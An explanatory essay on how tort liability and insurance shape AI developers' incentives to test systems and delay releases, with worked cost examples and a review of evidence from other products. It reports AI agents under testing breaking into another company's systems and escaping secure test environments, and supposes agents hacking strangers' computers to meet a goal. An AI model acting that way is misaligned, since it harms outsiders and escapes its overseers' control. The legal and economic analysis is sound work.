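# Liability and insurance as motives for testing AI systems and delaying their release

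## How liability and insurance put a price on harm

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. When a company's carelessness or its product injures someone, the injured person can sue, and a court can order the company to pay damages. Under a liability insurance contract, an insurer pays those damages for the company, up to a limit, in exchange for a fee. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for risks before releasing a product and to delay the release if it finds any, and an insurer that expects to pay part of the damages has a reason to ask what the company found. AI developers face both pressures, mostly under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs. In the United States, judges have developed tort law case by case, and it differs from state to state.

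Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent, a system that takes a goal from a user and carries out the steps on a computer by itself. The first business customer is a debt-collection firm. Some of the developer's engineers worry that the agent, when told to recover money, will break into computers belonging to people who have no dealings with either company, and they want another month to test for this. They have reason to worry, because in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as ABC News reported in *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such a break-in is a harm scenario, a specific way the system could injure people or damage property, described closely enough that someone could write a test for it. Whether the engineers get their month depends partly on how much a break-in would cost the developer,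 which would bear that cost only indirectly.

### From the injury to the developer's budget

Suppose the developer skips the extra test, and the agent gets into a freight company's servers and wipes its order records. Repairs and lost business cost the company $30 million. To recover any of it, the company has to discover that an AI agent was involved and link the damage to this developer, which can be hard. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI played a part.

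The freight company then has to decide to make a claim. Lawsuits take money and attention, and some victims don't sue. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing instead, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*.

A freight company that does sue probably won't get a verdict. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle, and that a case that runs its full course can take years or even decades. The law still affects settlements because both sides bargain based on what they think a court would do. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that claims settle for less when they are expensive or uncertain to prove. Settlements also leave the law vague. In January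 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle a closely watched Florida suit and four related ones, so no jury decided how careful the company should have been.

Suppose the freight company settles for $20 million. The developer's insurer pays some of that and the developer pays the rest, which can be a large share. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, the Financial Times found in 2025 that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, and that Anthropic was using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement.

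All of this happens long after the release, so it can affect the release only through the developer's forecast of it. This forecast, called expected liability, is the damages the developer would owe multiplied by the chance that the harm happens and the developer has to pay. If the developer puts the chance of such a break-in at 5 percent, and the chance that the victim then collects at 40 percent, a $20 million settlement adds $400,000 to its expected liability. The freight company's expected loss is 5 percent of $30 million, or $1.5 million, so the developer's forecast includes only a little over a quarter of the expected harm.

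The forecast can affect the decision before release, when managers weigh it against the month of testing, and again if the test goes badly and they have to choose between fixing the agent and shipping it. The insurer can also affect the decision when the developer buys or renews its cover, by asking for test results, charging more or refusing to insure the agent. A claim over one agent changes the forecast for the next one.

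### What a court would have to find

The developer's chance of having to pay depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, the freight company must prove that the developer took less than reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Judges and juries decide what was reasonable from earlier cases, expert opinion and industry practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat failing to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If other developers routinely test their agents for break-ins and this one did not, the freight company can cite the missing month of testing as evidence.

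Negligence law covers only some of the harm that AI agents could cause. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect courts to ask whether the developer omitted a particular precaution, but seldom whether it should have released the agent at all, much as courts do not ask whether a driver's trip was worth taking. The victim must also show that the precaution would have prevented the injury, which is difficult because nobody has a reliable way to prevent AI agents' failures. Negligence law also protects people mainly against bodily injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan notes that it covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so a consumer defrauded by a badly made AI sales agent might have no negligence claim against the developer. The freight company would have to argue that its wiped records are damaged property.

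Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbor's pet tiger and rubble from someone's dynamite. US courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. One standard formulation defines these as uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Releasing an AI agent might one day qualify. Weil and colleagues think most courts are unlikely to rule that way unless a major event pushes them to, but they advise developers not to dismiss the possibility.

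Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. It makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from a defective product. Lawyers often describe it as strict, but when the alleged defect is in the design or the warnings, courts apply a test close to negligence. The doctrine covers only products, and according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan adds that the doctrine would not cover harm from an agent that the developer uses only inside the company, since nobody bought it. For now, on Ramakrishnan's account, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

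Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

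If the freight company wins, the court awards compensatory damages to cover its loss. A court can add punitive damages, to punish the defendant and deter others, when the defendant's conduct was much worse than a lapse. A developer whose engineers had watched the agent break into outside machines, and whose managers released it anyway, would face a greater risk of punitive damages than one that ran a sensible test and missed the problem.

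### Who can be sued, and what a contract can change

The freight company could sue the developer, the debt-collection firm that put the agent to work, or the employee who typed the instruction. Weil and colleagues expect liability to fall mostly on developers and providers when an AI system is not good enough for its task or pursues something its user did not want. A user who knew the system's limits and deployed it anyway may also be liable. Someone who deliberately uses an AI system to do harm is liable, but is often judgment-proof, or unable to pay what a court could award. Victims then have a reason to sue someone who can pay, usually the developer.

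Companies can divide some of this liability between themselves by contract. The developer's contract with the debt-collection firm may cap what the developer owes the firm if the agent causes harm, or require the firm to reimburse the developer for other people's claims. Neither clause binds the freight company, which is not a party to the contract. A company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, and van der Merwe and colleagues stress that this duty does not come from contract. The freight company can therefore sue the developer for the full loss, and the developer can then try to recover the money from the debt-collection firm under the reimbursement clause. The caps may also fail to protect the developer. Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that its contractual limits may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its agents do,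 according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

Whether the victim is a customer or a stranger matters for testing as well as for contracts. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sorts accidents by this distinction and by whether the harm is small and frequent or large and rare. For customers, a small harm could come from following a chatbot's bad advice, and a large one from a coding agent introducing a bug that shuts down a client's core platform. For strangers, a small harm could come from a model reproducing an author's copyrighted text, and a large one from a model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes from other people's servers.

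Customers can protect themselves to some extent by paying less for a product they think is dangerous or by buying elsewhere, but strangers harmed by the product can't put that pressure on the seller. The debt-collection firm may even be satisfied with an agent that breaks into servers, as long as the debts are collected and nobody traces the intrusion. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, concludes from the economic literature that liability matters more for harm to strangers than for harm to customers, because the market already gives customers some protection. That literature is largely theoretical, and in its models the market works less well when buyers cannot see how safe a product is, which few buyers of an AI agent can.

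### What the insurer sells

The fee for insurance is the premium. The deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays first, the limit is the most the insurer will pay, and an exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. With a deductible of $1 million and a limit of $10 million above it, the developer pays the first $1 million of the freight company's settlement, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the developer pays the remaining $9 million. A policy usually has one limit for each claim and a higher one for the whole policy period. Trout explains that fifty lawsuits over one underlying error can count as a single claim, so if the same flaw causes the agent to enter fifty companies' servers, the insurer may owe its per-claim limit only once.

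AI companies buy much the same insurance policies as other companies. Trout describes what the first three in the table below might cover for an AI developer. The description of directors-and-officers cover comes from Wall Street Journal reporting that the Hindustan Times published as *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026). The last column applies these policies to the freight company, though a policy's exact wording could change any entry in that column.

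| Policy | What it is for | The wiped freight records |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Bodily injury and damage to physical property, for instance from an agent built into a machine | Poor fit, since nothing physical broke |
| Technology errors and omissions | Faulty work: wrong information, a bug in code, a transaction in breach of contract | Possible, though a customer's complaint fits more easily |
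| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks; unusually, claims that the developer's agent opened a security hole or worsened a breach | Possible under a few policies |
| Directors and officers | Claims against executives personally | No, but it might cover a later suit by shareholders against the executives who approved the release |

Losses caused by an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers do not fit clearly under any of these policies. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor, which helps the developer. But Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI as well. Some policies written for AI cover a model only if the buyer has declared it and uses it for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About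 AI and Insurance Exposures*. Such a policy would probably not cover a debt-collection agent that starts hacking. Coverage limits are also low. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, the Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

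For engineers who want a month for testing, the most important part of insurance may be underwriting, in which the insurer judges a risk and sets the price and conditions of cover. If the underwriter asks for evidence that the agent stays out of other people's computers, and charges less when it gets some, the developer saves money by testing now, whether or not anyone ever sues. If the underwriter charges the same either way, the developer has passed on part of its expected liability and so has less reason to test.

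### Other reasons to run the same test

The developer might run the test for reasons unrelated to damages. A regulator can order tests before a release or fine a company that skips them, even if no one has been hurt. Public authorities also sue. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in seeks an injunction, abatement of an alleged public nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. None of those remedies compensates a victim for losses. The developer may also want to protect its reputation, since a public break-in could drive away customers and staff even if the freight company never files a claim. And a large customer may insist on seeing test results before it signs.

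These pressures affect one another, so it is hard to attribute a particular test or delay to any one of them. Courts treat the breach of a safety regulation as strong evidence of negligence, so a new rule raises expected liability as well as the risk of a fine, though a developer that obeys the rule can still be found negligent. Business customers commonly expect a developer to carry general liability and cyber insurance before they will deal with it, so some of developers' demand for insurance comes from their customers. Isolating the effect of liability would require knowing what the developer would have done if the freight company had no right to sue. Companies rarely publish that information, and when one announces a delay after an incident, a regulator, a worried customer and a lawyer may all have asked for it.

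## When the threat of damages makes a safety test worth its cost

An extra month of testing looks like a bad deal if it protects only the freight company's records. The developer expects that break-in to cost it $400,000, and delaying a major product by a month could cost hundreds of times as much. The extra month is worth its cost only if the test guards against much larger losses, or a great many small ones. Scholars of law and economics, who study legal rules through the incentives they create, ask whether a precaution is worth its cost to society and whether the company that would pay for it has enough reason to do so.

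### When a precaution is worth taking

The best-known rule for judging a precaution comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended. He wrote that the answer depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the size of the loss if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P times L.

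Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours because hurried crews were constantly moving barges around a crowded wartime harbor. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. For the AI developer, the burden is the price of the test plus the cost of the delay. Taken literally, the formula compares that burden with all of the expected harm. But precautions rarely prevent all of it, so economists count only the part that the precaution would prevent.

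In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) models this comparison. A company spends x on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and h is the harm an accident causes. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The total cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm, or x + p(x)h. It is lowest at the level of care, x*, where one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by one dollar.

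Under strict liability, the company pays for its care and for all the harm, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and it chooses x*. Now suppose the rule is negligence and courts require exactly x*. A company that spends x* owes no damages. If it spends less, it owes h whenever an accident happens, which raises its total expected cost above x*. So it chooses x* again.

Under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it also has to work out x* and find out how careful the company was. Shavell notes that a court can't require a precaution it can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. How hard a developer's engineers tried to make an agent misbehave may be just as difficult to observe. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to make that effort even if nobody can check it.

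Suppose a strictly liable company expects to pay for only a fraction q of the harm. It minimizes x + q·p(x)h, and it stops spending on care once another dollar would prevent less than 1/q dollars of harm. If q is one half, the company passes up a precaution that would prevent $1.90 of harm for every dollar spent. The developer in the freight example expects to pay a little over a quarter of the expected harm, so it would want each dollar of care to prevent about $3.75 of harm. A strictly liable company's choice matches society's only when q equals 1. Under negligence, a company that meets the standard owes nothing, so it may take full care even if it expects to escape paying for some of the harm.

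Even a company that pays for all the harm it causes will not prevent every accident. Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, gives the example of a steam railroad whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. If the railroad has to pay for the fires, it may still run the trains, provided they are worth more than the crops, and recover some of the cost from its customers. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, see liability's flexibility as an advantage for AI because best practices are still emerging. Liability lets companies look for the right precautions, which a regulator would have to name in advance.

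A company that can pass the cost of liability on to its customers may also have less reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to other companies, which build products on it. Making the provider liable raises safety investment directly but also lowers it indirectly, and which effect is larger depends on how safety affects costs. In one case, investment does not change and the provider charges higher fees.

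### A test buys information

A test prevents harm only if the developer acts differently because of the result. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) therefore treats knowledge of a risk as something a company can acquire, with value only if it comes before the decision it might change.

Suppose a developer has a larger system than the debt-collection agent, and testing it would take four weeks and cost $5 million. The system would earn $50 million of profit a week, so the delay would cost another $200 million, for a total of $205 million. The developer puts the chance of a serious defect at 2 percent. If it releases a defective system, there is a 50 percent chance that the defect causes $30 billion of harm. Expected harm without the test is therefore 2 percent of 50 percent of $30 billion, or $300 million. The test catches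 80 percent of such defects, and the developer fixes whatever it catches, so the test prevents $240 million of expected harm, $35 million more than it costs. A strictly liable developer that expects to pay for all the harm would run the test.

If the developer expects to pay damages only half the time, the test saves it $120 million but costs $205 million, so it releases the system untested. The test is worthwhile only if the developer puts its chance of paying above about 85 percent.

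A negligence rule lowers that threshold. A developer that runs a reasonable test and misses the defect may owe nothing, so testing could save it the full $300 million of expected liability instead of $240 million. The developer would then run the test if it thought its chance of having to pay after skipping the test was above about 68 percent. At 50 percent, it would still skip the test.

Whether a test is worth running depends on how long it takes as well as on the size of the damages. Under strict liability, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm would accept a delay of up to 4.7 weeks for this test, while one that expects to pay half the time would accept up to 2.3 weeks. If the test could produce equally good results in two weeks, both developers would run it. Making a test faster can therefore make up for some of the missing liability.

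The example leaves out the cost of fixing a defect. The test has a 1.6 percent chance of finding a real one. If the repair took another 20 weeks, at a cost of $1 billion in delayed profit, the expected cost of the test would rise by $16 million, and a fully liable developer would still run it. The developer would skip the test only if the repair cost more than about $2.2 billion. False alarms would also raise the expected cost, by about $5 million if the test wrongly flagged one defect-free system in ten and each alarm took a week to clear up.

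The example also treats delayed profit as lost. Some of it may only arrive later, although a rival may win the customers in the meantime. The developer may not have $30 billion to pay. A test can also protect the developer's reputation or be reused for the next system, and the $240 million includes neither benefit.

Once a test finds a defect, the expected harm from releasing the system rises to 50 percent of $30 billion, or $15 billion. Even a developer that expects to pay damages only half the time then faces $7.5 billion of expected liability, and would spend a great deal to avoid it. Liability can therefore be strong enough to make a developer repair a known defect even when it is too weak to make the developer look for one.

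Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked which legal rules give companies the right incentive to investigate risks. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, Shavell found that strict liability leads an uninsured company to acquire as much information as is best for society. Under negligence, the result depends on details such as whether a court can blame the company for failing to investigate or only for taking too little care. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that insurance can leave a company better off not knowing the risk.

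### Damages decide which harm comes first

A developer usually doesn't have time to test for every harm scenario it worries about. In scenario A, an agent deletes its customers' databases. The customers have logs that show what happened, and a contract with the developer. In scenario B, the agent helps thieves take small sums from a very large number of strangers, few of whom ever learn that an AI system was involved. Suppose a test for either scenario would catch 80 percent of the problem.

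| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected harm | $100 million | $400 million |
| Chance that the developer pays | 90% | 10% |
| Expected liability | $90 million | $40 million |
| Expected harm that a test prevents | $80 million | $320 million |
| Expected damages that a test saves | $72 million | $32 million |

The developer tests for scenario A first, although a test for scenario B would prevent four times as much harm. If each test costs $50 million, the developer never tests for B.

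Higher damages for every kind of harm would not change the order. If courts doubled all awards, the test for B would save the developer $64 million and would be worth running, but A would still come first. For B to come first, victims would need a better chance of winning. If better records of what agents do raised that chance from 10 to 30 percent, the expected liability for B would be $120 million, more than for A.

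### What the calculation takes for granted

To prove that liability leads to efficient care, economists assume an ideal world. Trout describes it as one where everyone is rational and fully informed, markets have no failures, and courts work as the law intends. Liability can motivate a real developer to run a useful test under weaker conditions, but the argument still rests on five premises, and critics have a serious objection to each.

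Victims must be able to trace the harm to the developer and be willing to sue. Weil and Arnold expect that people will generally be able to attribute harm to a particular AI system, unlike harm from greenhouse gases. But victims may not sue if it costs too much. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident costs the victim $100 and a lawsuit would cost the victim $200, so nobody sues and the company takes no care. If the company expected a lawsuit, it would spend $1 on care and reduce the probability of an accident from 100 percent to 1 percent. The expected cost to society, including the occasional lawsuit, would fall from $100 to $4. But the victim decides whether to sue after the accident, and so has no reason to consider this benefit. Scenario B has the same problem, because its many victims each lose too little to sue.

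Courts also have to get the answer roughly right. A Cato Institute essay on the evidence finds that product liability has a mixed record, and attributes its failings mostly to defects in the law and the way courts handle cases. Judging the four-week test would be hard because the court would need to know how likely the defect had seemed before the release and how often the test would have caught it, and the developer's own engineers might disagree about both. Under strict liability, random errors by courts may do little harm, since a developer that cares only about its average costs would act on the average award it expects. Awards that were consistently too low would do more harm.

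The company must believe that the risk is real. Weil and Arnold argue that AI companies are often best placed to find cost-effective precautions. But Trout finds overconfidence widespread in the industry, which is young and has many venture-backed startups. Trout also warns of a winner's curse, in which the companies that go ahead tend to be the ones that have underestimated the risk. In the $30 billion example, a developer that puts the chance of a defect at 1 percent instead of 2 percent values the test at $120 million and skips it. Expecting to escape half of the liability has the same effect. A developer that makes both assumptions values the test at only $60 million.

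The test also has to be informative. Wentworth objects that negligence liability can reward tests that are mainly for show. Doctors order unnecessary tests because they believe this protects them from malpractice suits, while hospitals neglect handwashing, even though it prevents a lot of harm. A developer could similarly run a $20 million test that finds nothing useful but impresses juries. If the test lowered the developer's chance of paying damages from 50 to 30 percent, it would save the developer $60 million and be worth running, while the $205 million test that finds defects would not be. Wentworth's remedy is to make doctors and hospitals liable for any harm that happens under their watch. Under such a rule, a test would help the defendant only by preventing harm.

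Finally, the developer must be able to act on what it finds. No method yet reliably prevents AI agents from failing, so after a bad result the developer may have to either shelve the system or release it with a record that it knew about the danger. Some developers might therefore prefer not to test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a related problem, in which companies can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can advertise a good result and stay silent about a bad one. Buyers become suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether the company found a problem or never looked. If the law forces companies to disclose every result, a bad one reduces their sales more, so fewer companies investigate.

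Polinsky and Shavell find this effect when companies are not liable and when they are liable for negligence. Under strict liability it disappears in their model, because buyers expect full compensation and no longer care about the risk. The model covers lost sales but not lawsuits, which can also force a company to hand over unfavorable results. The victim's lawyers can then use those results to show that the company knew about the risk.

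However, not knowing about a defect is not a safe defense. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites case law that treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, and argues for holding AI developers to the standard of a prudent expert. A court could therefore treat a developer that never tested as if it had known about the defect. The victim would still have to prove what a reasonable test would have found, which is harder than presenting the developer's own test report as evidence.

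### What happened with other products

It is hard to measure whether the threat of damages makes companies more careful. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* calls tort liability America's current default way of governing the development of the most advanced AI, but the evidence that it works for other products is thin. According to *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability*, there are generally no data on how liability affects the care companies take. Most researchers have looked instead at whether accidents became less common when liability increased.

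In a *Harvard Law Review* article, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reviewed the main statistical studies and found little sign that product liability had reduced accidents. In one of the earliest studies, George Priest found no discernible effect on accident rates during the 1970s and 1980s, when product liability expanded greatly in the United States. Priest's figures included many accidents that had nothing to do with defective products, so a small improvement might not have shown up in them.

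Studies of particular industries reached similar results:

- **Small aircraft.** Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for years, but it fell more slowly after liability increased. One later study even found that strict liability had raised the accident rate, because fewer people bought new planes and more flew old ones.
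- **Cars.** John Graham compared liability with motor vehicle deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found no statistically significant effect. Graham also studied five safety problems, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, and concluded that manufacturers had responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation.
- **Childhood vaccines.** Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.

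Polinsky and Shavell concluded that product liability had probably done little for safety in these three industries, and would do little for many other widely sold products. They pointed out that customers and regulators already push manufacturers toward safety. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, for example, the brand's market share fell from 35 percent to 5 percent.

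Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the evidence could not support this conclusion. The studies were few and relied on rough measures. They mostly tested what happened when courts moved from negligence to stricter product liability, and none tested what would happen if injured customers could not sue at all. Goldberg and Zipursky also read Graham's work on cars differently. Graham thought that other pressures would eventually have produced each safety improvement, but that liability had contributed to most of them and brought some about sooner. This difference in timing matters a great deal when a company is deciding whether to test before a release.

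Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products. A plane's buyer often flies in it, and many of the features that keep it in the air also keep its passengers safe. A vaccine maker has few alternative designs to choose from, even if many people sue. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, based on interviews with executives at large companies. It suggested that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though executives often could not tell what the law required them to change. AI developers face a similar uncertainty, because courts have said little about what a reasonable test would be.

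More recent evidence on product design is somewhat more favorable. Galasso and Luo (2024) found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that lawsuits appear to lead medical device companies to develop safer devices. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2024) describes two earlier studies in which a higher risk of liability was associated with more research, development and patenting. These findings suggest that liability can affect what companies work on, but they don't show that a company ran a particular safety test because of a possible lawsuit.

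If the threat of damages prevents many injuries, there should be more injuries when lawmakers weaken liability. Courtemanche and colleagues reviewed studies of medical malpractice and found that, on balance, caps on damages for pain and suffering reduced doctors' liability risk without making patients' outcomes worse. Rubin and Shepherd examined accidental deaths not involving motor vehicles and found that several limits on liability, including product liability reform, were associated with fewer deaths. One possible reason is that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper. But they also found that changing the rule that lets victims collect full damages even when their own insurance has paid was associated with more deaths.

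Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths Relies on Junk Science* (2005) attacked the study, which had credited the reforms with preventing an estimated 14,222 deaths between 1981 and 2000. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns against such reforms, was not a neutral critic. Still, a correlation between legal reforms and deaths from many kinds of accident is weak evidence about how carefully companies test their products.

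Liability may also make companies more careful and their customers less so. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, make this argument about small aircraft, whose owners have considerable control over the risk of an accident. Compensation reduces the owner's loss from an accident, and with it the owner's reason to invest in safety. A debt-collection firm might likewise supervise its agent less closely if it expected the developer to pay for the agent's mistakes. The freight company differs because it didn't choose the agent and can do little about how the agent behaves.

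That difference limits how much we can learn about AI from the disappointing results for aircraft, cars and vaccines. Those results mostly concern products that injure their users, in industries that regulators already watch closely. Polinsky and Shavell, like Trout, see a stronger case for liability when the victims are strangers, like the freight company.

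## When liability delays a release or slows development

A developer that runs the four-week test releases its system four weeks late and then sells it to as many customers as it can. Liability can also lead a developer to sell to fewer customers at first, or to give up on a product. People who say that liability slows AI down may mean any of these responses, some of which prevent much more harm than others.

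### Kinds of delay

Economists distinguish a company's care level, which is how cautiously it does something, from its activity level, which is how much of it the company does. Trout gives the example of driving, in which care is how cautiously someone drives each mile and activity is how many miles they drive.

| What the developer does | Care or activity | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for a test result | More care | Work on the next system can continue |
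| Releases to fewer users at first | Both: fewer people face the risk, and the developer learns from them | Little, unless the developer needs the income |
| Drops a product | Less activity | The same model may stay on sale in other products |
| Postpones a training run | More care if it uses the time to improve security; less activity if it trains fewer systems | Later systems may be delayed too |
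| Leaves the field | Less activity | Rivals may take over its customers and staff |

A careful developer owes nothing under a negligence rule, so it has little reason to reduce its activity. Suppose a product would earn $40 million over its lifetime and cause $60 million of expected harm to strangers, even after every reasonable test. The developer would release it under negligence, but would drop it under strict liability if it expected to pay for all the harm.

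Dropping the product is better for society unless other people would gain at least $20 million from it beyond what the developer earns. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule partly because risky activities can bring benefits that nobody pays the company for. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it does to strangers but gets no credit for the good it does them.

### Why damages affect release more than training

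Training an AI model usually injures nobody. Most harm comes later, when people use the system, and the developer can still cancel the release after training. This weakens the effect of liability on the decision to train.

In the testing example, a strictly liable developer that expects to pay for all the harm would spend $205 million on the test and the delay, and expect to owe another $60 million for defects the test missed. At $50 million of profit a week, the system would earn back that total in less than six weeks. Liability would stop the developer from training the system only if the project was barely profitable anyway. If the test found a defect, the developer might shelve the system, but only after training it. Its researchers could still use the system internally, perhaps to help build the next one.

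Liability creates different incentives when the harm happens before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. The victim of such a break-in could argue that the developer negligently failed to isolate the test, even though nobody had bought the system. The developer can respond by taking more care to isolate its tests or by running fewer dangerous ones. Running fewer tests might make the test period safer but the eventual release more dangerous.

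OpenAI paused training for a second time in September 2026 after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, according to a headline beside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A company might pause after such an incident to find out what went wrong, so the pause alone is weak evidence that liability slows training.

A developer can also be liable in negligence for a system it uses only internally, if the system injures someone outside the company. But when an internal agent ruins the developer's own research, nobody else has a claim. If the agent introduces a flaw into the next model, a person injured by that model two years later would find it very hard to trace the injury to the agent. Liability therefore gives a developer more reason to keep an internal system away from other people's computers than to limit what the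 system does for the developer's research.

### When rivals raise the cost of waiting

Suppose customers who cannot buy the developer's system sign up with a rival and stay there. Each week of delay then costs $80 million instead of $50 million, and the four-week test costs $325 million. The test would reduce the developer's expected damages by $240 million under strict liability, or $300 million under negligence, so the developer would lose money by running it under either rule. A two-week test that worked equally well would cost $165 million and would still save the developer money under either rule.

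The developer loses the extra $30 million a week, but most of it goes to its rival. If the rival's system is just as useful and safe, society has as much reason to want the test as before. Even a developer that paid for every injury it caused would therefore release too early, because it counts the money it loses to the rival as a cost of waiting.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, describes AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which every company might prefer to slow down, but none can trust the others not to take advantage. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots until he realized that they were coming whether he built them or not.

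One remedy is to make every rival liable. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes imposing strict liability for catastrophic harm on everyone who develops and releases the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published the proposal.

Whether this restores the incentive to test depends on how much a developer could gain by releasing first. If its rivals spend the same four weeks testing, they have no new product that could take its customers, so waiting again costs $50 million a week and the test is worth running. But the developer could also skip the test, release early and take customers from its rivals. If that head start is worth another $30 million a week, testing costs $325 million, even though every developer faces the same damages. The developer would then test only if doing so reduced its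 expected damages by more than that amount.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, models this rush. Two developers are each improving a system. Waiting makes the system better and safer, but the first to release gets more than half the market. Both would like to wait, but each knows that the other could release just before it. In equilibrium, they release as soon as releasing first is worth at least as much as releasing second at the best later date.

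In Qi's formulas, competition can greatly shorten the time before release. Suppose, for illustration, that a system loses about 63 percent of its remaining shortcomings each year and the developer discounts future profits at 10 percent a year. A developer without rivals would release after 2.4 years. If it has competition and the first mover gets 60 percent of the market, it would release in less than nine months.

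In Qi's model, charging developers for harm helps but does not end the rush to release. A minimum safety standard for every release can end it, because no developer gains by finishing before meeting the standard. A compulsory waiting period makes things worse. If developers have to freeze a system for three months before releasing it, they declare it finished three months earlier and release a worse system on the same date. That result depends on the freeze, since a developer that could keep fixing defects might use the time well. Qi also assumes that more development always makes a system safer, which is doubtful when a more capable system can do more damage.

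Competition can also reduce the effort companies put into finding harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model companies that divide their resources between building a product and investigating its dangers. In their numerical example, a company without rivals devotes 47.5 percent of its resources to investigation. With one rival, neither company investigates if the one that puts more into its product wins the market fairly predictably. If luck plays a larger part, each uses about 31 percent of its resources for investigation.

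In that last case there is a 52 percent chance that at least one of them discovers the harm, compared with 47.5 percent for the single company. But in the model, whatever one company learns becomes public. AI developers can keep their test results private, and a defect in one system may not exist in another, so two low-effort investigations may be less useful than they are in the model.

Under Friedman's proposal, if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares. This would give developers a financial reason to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common safety practices.

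### Foreign developers and open-weight models

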